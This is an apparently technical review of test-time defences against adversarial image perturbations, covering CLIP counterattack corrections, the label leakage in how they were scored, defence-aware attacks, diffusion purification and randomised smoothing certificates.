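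Suppose an image's position is a single number, positive if CLIP classifies the image correctly and negative if not. A misclassified image starts at −1, and the attack moves it to −11. The altered copies undo half of the attack, so their average lies at −6, a shift of 5. Moving the image by twice this shift returns it to −1, where it is still misclassified. Moving it by 2.5 times the shift takes it to +1.5, which the benchmark counts as a successful defence. If a stronger attack moves the image to −21, the shift is 10 and the final position is +4, so the defence looks better as the attack gets stronger.

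Malik and colleagues found this pattern in two defences, one of them by Brahma and Biswas. Both average the embeddings of noisy copies of an image and move the image's embedding towards or past that average. The test covered 12 datasets with 142,606 images, about a third of which CLIP misclassifies without an attack. With the strongest corrections, CLIP classified about two-thirds of these misclassified images correctly after they were attacked and corrected. Measured robust accuracy reached 73.5% at an attack budget of 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255, above CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5%.

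A control experiment shows that the information the correction uses comes from the attack. When Malik and colleagues corrected the same misclassified images without attacking them first, almost none were classified correctly.

DBD shows the same effect. Of the images that CLIP misclassified before the attack, between 84.6% and 95.8% were classified correctly after the attack and defence, depending on the dataset. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* presents this as the defence correcting genuine errors. But a real attacker has no reason to alter an image that the system already misclassifies, and without the attack the defence has nothing to reverse.

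By default, AutoAttack does not alter images that the model already misclassifies, which seems to remove most of the leak. On six datasets, with perturbations of up to 4/255, DBD's accuracy was about 92% against PGD but 69.8% against AutoAttack, close to CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%.

### Scoring only images that were right before the attack

To correct this, Malik and colleagues attack only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and pass the others through the defence unaltered. When they tested the two defences this way, neither scored above CLIP's clean accuracy at any setting.

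Under the usual definition of robust accuracy, a system must withstand every allowed perturbation, including no change at all, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy. ATAC's reported robust accuracy is 80.94%, but by this definition it can be at most 60.20%, its clean accuracy.

The leak is smaller at the settings some defences use. With the published settings of Brahma and Biswas, the leak added 3.7 points at 1/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The table gives results from Malik and colleagues under the corrected scoring, averaged over the 12 datasets. The attack is 10-step PGD on undefended CLIP.

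| Defence | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 61.93% | 14.15% | 0.67% | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| TTC | 62.57% | 32.35% | 23.31% | 9.74% | 5.52% |
| Brahma and Biswas | 62.70% | 47.42% | 46.85% | 28.14% | 10.64% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

Xing and colleagues' results for TTC at 1/255 average 40.6% on the same 12 datasets, about 8 points higher. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because their clean accuracy was also 3 points higher, which suggests that the settings differed.

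ReACT-CLIP, the new defence in the last row, adapts the correction to each image. It adds weak and then stronger noise and computes

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low,

where d_low and d_high are the distances that the two noises move the embedding. Attacked images tend to have a higher r, and r grows with the attack budget. The defence then averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies, using more noise when r is high, and moves the image's embedding twice as far as this average. It makes the correction only if r, plus a measure of how much the class probabilities change under a mild alteration, is at least 0.7.

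ReACT-CLIP's scores hardly change between 1/255 and 16/255, which suggests that the attack is weak. Any perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 16/255, so a good attack would do at least as well with the larger budget, but the score is lowest at the smallest budget. Plain PGD wastes the extra budget on a system like this, because pushing the embedding further only makes the attack easier to recognise and reverse. None of the attacks on ReACT-CLIP was designed to account for the defence.

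Even without the leak, the gains against unaware attackers are large. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* includes a test in which PGD moves each image away from CLIP's own prediction instead of the true label, so the perturbation can't reveal a true label that CLIP got wrong. In this test, DBD scored 66.8% on six datasets at 4/255, just below the clean accuracy of 67.5%, while undefended CLIP scored 2.9%. The correction therefore seems to restore nearly every prediction that the attack changed.

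An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can still leave fewer traces for it to use. Su and Balogh tested ATAC on six datasets against attackers with different objectives. ATAC's accuracy was 81.4% under standard PGD, 54.1% when the attack stopped at the first wrong label, and 35.4% when it aimed for a chosen wrong class. Undefended CLIP scored less than 1% in all three tests. The 54.1% may still include some leakage, because on a dataset of textures ATAC scored 49.7% under the same attack, which is higher than CLIP's 40.6% on clean images.

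### Attacks that include the correction

Su and Balogh also built two correction-aware attacks on ATAC. One tries to keep the embedding shifts inconsistent so that the correction never starts. The other makes the shifts agree, which triggers the correction, and averages gradients over the altered copies to search for a perturbation that makes the whole system misclassify the image. For TTC, they used an attack that Xing and colleagues had proposed, which looks for an image whose embedding barely moves under the counterattack.

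For DBD, the aware attack used BPDA and averaged over the random alterations. Where there were two aware attacks, the table gives the result of the stronger one. The ATAC and TTC figures are averages over six datasets, and the DBD figures are for Caltech101, a set of photographs of common objects.

| Defence | Attack budget | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 4/255 | 16.5% | 1.1% |
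| ATAC | 4/255 | 79.7% | 7.7% |
| DBD, ResNet-50 encoder | 1/255 | 98.7% | 50.8% |
| DBD, ViT-B/16 encoder | 4/255 | 99.4% | 1.3% |

At 4/255, almost none of the robust accuracy remains. The ATAC and TTC scores are rough, because they are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the test used at most 240 images from each dataset. But sampling error can't explain a fall from 80% to 8%.

Avoiding ATAC's correction left 24.6% accuracy, and triggering it worked much better for the attacker. Su and Balogh explain that raising the true class's loss tends to make the shifts agree, so an attack that also tries to scatter them has conflicting goals. DBD's defence-aware attack also left the shifts in agreement, but made them point away from the true class. About 81% of the images were still above DBD's detection threshold, so a system that could refuse suspicious images might catch many of them, although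 the attack wasn't trying to avoid detection.

DBD's 50.8% accuracy under the aware attack at 1/255 is more encouraging, since undefended CLIP scored 2.1% against an ordinary attack. But the aware attack took only 10 steps at 1/255, compared with 100 at 4/255, and the two tests used different encoders. A ResNet-50 encoder adversarially trained with TeCoA did better at 1/255, keeping 64.1% on the same dataset, although its clean accuracy was 78.2%, compared with DBD's 90.1%.

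### Backdoor as Probe

Wang and colleagues report a smaller loss against an attacker who knows about the defence. Their method, Backdoor as Probe (BaP), borrows from backdoor attacks, in which someone secretly alters a model so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen response. BaP uses the general effect of adversarial attacks as the trigger.

To build it, Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged the change in the activations at one layer. They kept the part of this change that lies in directions clean images rarely use, which gives the trigger t. They then chose a response direction y in a similar way, starting from the text "a white teapot", and added a small change to that layer's weights W:

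W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖².

BaP slightly changes the encoder's weights, so it isn't purely an input correction. After this edit, an activation equal to t produces an extra output of exactly y. Clean images contain little of t, so they produce little extra output. The choice of text hardly matters, since "a red sports car" gave the same average accuracy.

BaP leaves an image unchanged if the image's response is below a threshold that 95% of clean ImageNet images fall under. Otherwise it changes the pixels by up to 4/255 in three steps. The first two push the embedding away from its original position, as in TTC, and the third moves the activations towards those of clean images. Most of the gain comes from the first two steps, without which average robust accuracy over the 16 datasets drops from 52.3% to 22.3%. Undefended CLIP scores 1.0% under the same attack, 10-step PGD at 1/255. BaP lowers clean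 accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1%.

Some of the gain may be leakage. On a dataset of aircraft models, BaP scores 22.4% under attack and 20.7% without one.

For the aware test, Wang and colleagues attacked the edited encoder on ImageNet and penalised any response above the threshold. The attack maximised

L(f′(x), y) − β · max(0, p(x) − τ),

where f′ is the edited model, y the true label, p(x) the response, τ the threshold, and β the weight on avoiding detection. Robust accuracy fell from 39.6% with β = 0 to 27.2% with β = 0.1, then rose to 34.7% with β = 1, because the attack was spending too much effort on avoiding detection. On the same 27.2% attack, the model without BaP scored 0.3%.

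The 27.2% would be impressive if it held up. An adversarially trained CLIP ResNet-50 in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* has 28.1% accuracy under attack on ImageNet at the same budget, but its clean accuracy is 48.4%, compared with BaP's 60.3%.

The attack was weak, though. Its objective was to fool the edited model and avoid the detector, but it didn't include the corrected image, so nothing in the attack kept a detected image misclassified after BaP corrected it. A stronger attack would apply BPDA to the three correction steps, average over several random starts and use more than 10 steps. It would also count an image as correct only if it was classified correctly at every value of β. That last change alone can't raise the 27.2% and would probably lower it.

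Wang and colleagues tested the aware attack only at 1/255. BaP's accuracy would probably drop sharply at 4/255, because BaP gets most of its gain from the same kind of step as TTC, which lost nearly everything to an aware attack of that size. Even when the attack doesn't target the correction, a better optimiser does much more damage. On the fine-grained datasets at 4/255, BaP's accuracy falls from 43.1% against PGD to 17.4% against the targeted attack from AutoAttack.

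### Which attackers these defences stop

The gains on ordinary CLIP are well established against an attacker who runs standard PGD on the public model and doesn't expect a correction. They remain large once the leak is removed. Malik and colleagues, too, consider this attacker realistic. That may be true of someone who makes adversarial images for any system that uses CLIP, but it is less convincing for someone targeting a particular system, since several of these methods have public code.

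Against an attacker who knew about the correction, the three defences tested lost almost all of their robustness at 4/255. At 1/255, the results of 50.8% for DBD and 27.2% for BaP are best read as upper bounds because the attacks were short. These results therefore don't show that correction alone can make an ordinary encoder robust. Most of the gain comes from reversing a trail that standard attacks leave, and an attacker who knows about the correction can leave a misleading trail.

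## Protecting an ordinary classifier with a separate model of the data

The corrections for CLIP take their direction from the same network that the attacker has fooled. A separately trained generative model of images can provide the direction instead. The classifier then only has to label natural-looking images correctly, which an ordinary network does well. However, an attacker with full access can compute gradients through the generative model too.

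### Early purifiers

PixelDefend (2017) made small changes to move an input towards the training distribution. It used an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. In 2018, Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of random numbers into an image. Defense-GAN searched for the list whose image came closest to the input, then classified that image. This removes any attack pattern or real detail that the GAN can't produce.

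Neither kind of model held up well against attackers who knew about the purifier. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) list PixelDefend at 9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also tested newer GANs on portrait photographs, using a classifier that detects glasses. Robust accuracy at 16/255 was 10.80% when the defender searched for the best list of numbers, and 75.00% when a second network predicted the list directly.

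Other researchers trained energy-based models on images and then moved each input image toward lower energy in small random steps, typically more than 1,000 per image.

### Following the gradient of the log-density

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, needed only a few steps. Their model learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density:

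s(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x) = −∇ₓE(x).

The unknown constant Z disappears because it doesn't depend on x. To train the score network, they add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image x, which gives a noisy image x̃, and minimise the average of

‖x̃ + σ² s(x̃) − x‖².

The network thus learns the direction from a noisy image back to the original. Its training fits the gradient directly, whereas training for classification does not constrain the gradient of a classifier's energy.

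The correction works as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel value.
2. Compute the score and move the image a step along it.
3. Repeat step 2 up to ten times, stopping early if the steps become very small.
4. Do all of this for ten noisy copies of the picture, average the classifier's probabilities, and choose the class with the highest average.

A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64/255, eight times the usual limit on an adversarial perturbation, so the noise overwhelms the adversarial pattern. The noise also makes the image resemble the inputs used to train the score network. Yoon and colleagues found that without the added noise, the method was vulnerable to strong attacks on the full procedure.

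The 69.71% robust accuracy they reported on CIFAR-10 came from an attack with BPDA. Croce and colleagues found BPDA unnecessary because the purifier consists only of neural network passes, which the attacker can differentiate through. Ten attack steps, each using exact gradients averaged over 200 random runs, reduced robust accuracy to the audit's 33.7%.

That is still far above the 0.0% of the ordinary classifier alone and what using the classifier's own signals achieved for ordinary networks in the same audit. But it is well below the roughly 60% of the adversarially trained networks in that audit, and the purifier makes classification 176 times slower.

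### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models extend the same idea to many noise levels. In training, a forward process gradually turns images into pure noise, and a network learns to reverse it. Nie and colleagues used such a model in DiffPure, which adds only part of the noise and then runs the process back. The noisy picture at time t\* is

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x′ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* goes from 0 to 1. If α is 0.9, for example, the noise has a standard deviation equivalent to about 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, more than five times an attack of 8/255. From there, the model removes the noise in many small steps, each of which also adds a little fresh noise. The classifier labels the final image.

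The time t\* takes the place of a correction budget. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the forward process continues, which favours a large t\*. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, which grows with t\* because more noise hides more of the picture. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, raising t\* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% but raised robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40%. *DiffAttack* (2023) likewise found that a moderate t\* works best. A short process makes the attacker's gradients easier to compute, and a long one damages too many images.

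Nie and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to differentiate through the purifier, and reported 70.64% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 44.39% with a WideResNet-50-2 classifier and 43.18% with DeiT-S, a vision transformer. All three figures were higher than those of the comparable adversarially trained networks they listed.

DiffPure also seemed less specific to one type of attack. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 49.0% on those attacks, but 19.2% on ℓ2 attacks and 4.8% on attacks that shift pixels. An ordinary network behind DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% respectively.

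### Better gradients and repeated runs

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak*, published at NeurIPS 2025, that two flaws had inflated these results.

The first problem was in how attackers computed gradients. Differentiating through the whole reverse process takes so much memory that attackers either approximate the gradient or recompute parts of the process as they go. Kassis and colleagues found errors in the earlier programs that did this. In some, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others averaged too few random runs. With these errors fixed, a ten-step attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study.

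The second flaw was in the scoring. DiffPure is random, so the same picture may get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next, but most studies purified each attacked picture only once. Kassis and colleagues purified each picture several times, with ten runs on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, and scored the results in two ways. The first counts the attack as successful if any run gives a wrong label. The second uses the majority label across runs, which is also a better defence than purifying once.

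The table gives DiffPure's results on 256 images from each dataset. The first two attack columns use AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean, majority vote | Attacked, every run correct | Attacked, majority vote | Low-frequency attack, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 91.02% | 17.19% | 39.45% | 3.13% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 12.11% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
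| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.34% | 21.09% | 32.81% | 0.00% |

The "every run correct" column is very strict because the attack checks its runs at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error. On CIFAR-10 it may get 1,000 chances, so a picture with a 1% chance of error per run would almost certainly fail. This is a fair measure if an attacker can keep resubmitting a picture, as with a spam filter, but it is less informative for a system that processes each picture once. The majority vote is a better guide to how well purification can work, and its accuracy under attack is about 30% to 40%. The best adversarially trained networks reach 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet at the same budgets.

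Kassis and colleagues argue that the defence fails because the diffusion model is itself a neural network. The claim that purification returns a natural image of the right class assumes that the model estimates the score correctly on any input. They prove that an attack with exact gradients in effect optimises the whole reverse process, steering the model's estimates towards images that the classifier mislabels. The theorem doesn't establish how often the attack succeeds, so the case against DiffPure rests on the experiments.

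One of those experiments supports the explanation. The attack from DiffAttack adds losses at intermediate steps to push the purification off course, which shouldn't help if exact gradients already do this. With corrected gradients, that attack left DeiT-S with 25.00% accuracy when every run had to be correct and 42.21% with the vote. The plain attack left it with 21.09% and 32.81%.

BPDA with the identity in place of the purifier is a much weaker attack than one that uses exact gradients. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with the majority vote had an accuracy of 72.27% under BPDA and 39.45% under the exact-gradient attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to diffusion purifiers changing even clean images considerably. The identity is a reasonable stand-in for blurring and JPEG compression because they leave a clean image almost unchanged.

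The error was even larger for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 92%. The attacker's gradient can reach the input only through the guidance, and computing that gradient requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. When Kassis and colleagues included them, accuracy fell to 25.78% and 27.73% on two classifiers, even with a majority vote.

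The low-frequency attack in the last column of the table changes neighbouring pixels together, which makes the perturbation smooth and hard to remove by adding noise. The attack limits the change with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, rather than an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, so these results don't show that DiffPure has no robustness within the usual budgets. Adversarial training doesn't solve the problem either, since the same attack left 0.78% accuracy with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier behind DiffPure.

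### Adding a model of the attack

DiffPure's model knows only what clean images look like. Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, add a second model that has learned what adversarial perturbations look like. Their correction lowers the score

J(z) = −log p(z) − λ log q(z − x′),

where p is the diffusion model's density for clean images, q is the density of the perturbation model, and λ sets the balance between them. The first term pulls the picture towards natural images. The second favours corrections that look like the removal of an attack, whereas a simple distance penalty would treat a change to the adversarial pattern and a change to a cat's ear alike.

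*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), a follow-up, re-tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier. On its own, the classifier has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. All three attacks targeted the classifier and the purifier together.

| Attack | Images | Accuracy with Adversary Aware Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | Not stated | 85.12% |
| AutoAttack at 8/255, through the full optimisation | 128 | 85.54% |
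| DiffBreak's low-frequency attack | 64 | 85.41% |

In the same study, a version of DiffPure scored 0.0% against the low-frequency attack. If the first two results hold, an ordinary classifier with this purifier is about ten points more robust than the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

There are reasons to wait for an outside test. The results come from the group that built the method, and with 128 images the standard error is about 3 points. The PGD attack also used an approximate gradient. For TARO, the group's newer method, the same kind of approximation gave 88.27%, while AutoAttack through the full optimisation gave 71.09%. Adversary Aware Optimization showed no such fall, which counts in its favour, but TARO's 17-point difference shows how much the choice of gradient can affect the result.

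The perturbation model also has to learn from generated attacks, so the defence may work less well against unfamiliar ones. TARO avoids this by using only the diffusion model, at two or three noise levels. Heavy noise suppresses the attack but loses detail, while light noise keeps the detail but also some of the attack. TARO therefore starts from the heavily denoised image and adds back a multiple of the difference between it and the lightly denoised one. Combining TARO with the perturbation model gave the best result against AutoAttack, 87.50%.

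### What the noise contributes

Purifiers of this kind could work by removing the attack or by making the outcome too random for the attacker to control. Nie and colleagues partly separated these two explanations by replacing DiffPure's random reverse process with a deterministic one that uses the same diffusion model. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, so clean images were no harder to classify, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

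*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion purifiers against an attacker who could predict their random choices. It concluded that these purifiers mostly evade attacks through randomness and have little ability to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that purification rarely restores the network's original response, and more often smooths the effect of small perturbations into a consistent direction.

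Randomness can make a system look robust because the attacker has averaged too few runs, and more computation removes that protection. But noise can also give real protection, because a small change to the image has little effect on the average result over many noisy copies. Randomised smoothing turns this effect into a mathematical guarantee.

### A guarantee from noise and a vote

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of a picture, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common label:

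g(x) = the class c that maximises P[ f(x + δ) = c ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Suppose f gives the correct label on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. An attack that moves the picture by an ℓ2 distance r moves every noisy copy by the same amount. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, with all the wrongly labelled copies on the far side. The noise along the attack direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the picture. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with a probability of 90%.

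After the attack, the share of correct copies is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This stays above one half, and the vote stays correct, as long as r is smaller than the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. At worst, an attack of length 0.5 reduces the share of correct copies from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. More noise also makes the pictures harder to classify, so it doesn't always give a larger radius. If doubling σ to 1 lowers p to 0.7, the radius shrinks to 0.52.

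*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly more general formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the two most common labels. It reduces to the simpler formula if all the remaining copies get the same wrong label.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the defender classifies many noisy copies of the picture and uses a cautious lower estimate of p. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with a radius of at least a given size. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against stronger attacks, whereas accuracy measured under a particular attack is an upper bound.

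### Making noisy pictures readable

The guarantee holds for any classifier f, but it is of little use for an ordinary one, which can't classify very noisy pictures accurately. Salman and colleagues therefore put a denoiser in front of the classifier and treated the two together as f. They trained the denoiser so that the classifier would give each denoised picture the same label as the clean original, and left the classifier unchanged. They also trained denoisers on substitute classifiers, and used these to protect commercial image-recognition services whose networks they couldn't inspect. At a radius of 0.5, a denoiser trained on substitutes certified 31% of pictures on ImageNet, compared with 33% for one trained on the classifier itself. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, at 20% compared with 41%.

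Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, showed that the defender doesn't have to train anything. They combined a publicly available diffusion model with a publicly available classifier:

1. Choose σ and find the time t\* at which the diffusion model expects that much noise, so that (1 − α(t\*))/α(t\*) = σ².
2. Add the noise to the picture and multiply the result by √α(t\*).
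3. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean picture in a single step.
4. Classify the estimate.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new noise, count the labels, and return the most common one.

(The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halve the resulting radius to put it on the usual scale from 0 to 1.)

The single step in the third stage is much faster than DiffPure's long reverse process, and classifiers were also more accurate on its output. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each further step adds new noise and can only destroy information about the original picture. A full reverse process would also have to generate the missing details, so the diffusion model would be doing part of the classification.

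The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at three ℓ2 radii. BEiT is a large vision transformer with 88.6% accuracy on clean images.

| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, denoiser from Salman and colleagues | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 52% | 39% | 29% |
| Ordinary BEiT, diffusion model from Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |

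The first two rows use the same classifier, so the denoiser accounts for the whole rise from 4% to 33%. The result in the last row is also partly due to a much stronger classifier. At a radius of 0.5, the last row's system scored 14 points above the best earlier result, including those from networks trained specifically for smoothing, but at a radius of 3 it was behind the best specialised systems. On CIFAR-10, the same approach certified 63.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 32.1% at 1.0.

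This is the clearest case in which a correction makes an ordinary classifier robust. The denoiser is meant to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender has just added, and Salman and colleagues say explicitly that it isn't meant to remove adversarial noise. The protection comes from the noise and the vote, and the denoiser keeps p high enough for the vote to give a guarantee. The denoiser may well have adversarial examples of its own, as DiffPure's diffusion model does, but within the certified radius they can't change the result.

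The denoiser's mistakes still matter, because they lower p. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the single-step estimate as

x̂ = x + √((1 − α)/α) · (ε − ε̃),

where ε is the noise that the defender added and ε̃ is the model's estimate of it. Any error in that estimate stays in the picture, and the factor in front grows with the noise level. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised pictures moved further from the originals as the noise increased, so the classifier received inputs less like its training data. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on denoised pictures, choosing the noise to cause as many errors as possible. They reported the best certified ℓ2 results up to that point on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but with a classifier that is no longer an ordinary one.

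### How much the certificate covers

The certified radii are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ attacks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. On a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture, it covers only about a third of one brightness step (1/255). The usual ImageNet attack of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1, and the ImageNet system from Carlini and colleagues certifies only 13.1% of pictures at a radius of 3, about half that. The 71.1% therefore can't be compared with the 62.12% of the best adversarially trained ImageNet network, which was tested against a far larger perturbation.

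Smoothing also needs many passes through the system. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each CIFAR-10 picture and 10,000 for each ImageNet picture. Their CIFAR-10 system processed 825 copies a second, so one certificate took about two minutes. A defender who needs only a label can use far fewer copies, but has no measured radius for that picture. Kassis and colleagues give the amount of computation and the small ℓ2 radii as their reasons for studying purifiers without certificates.
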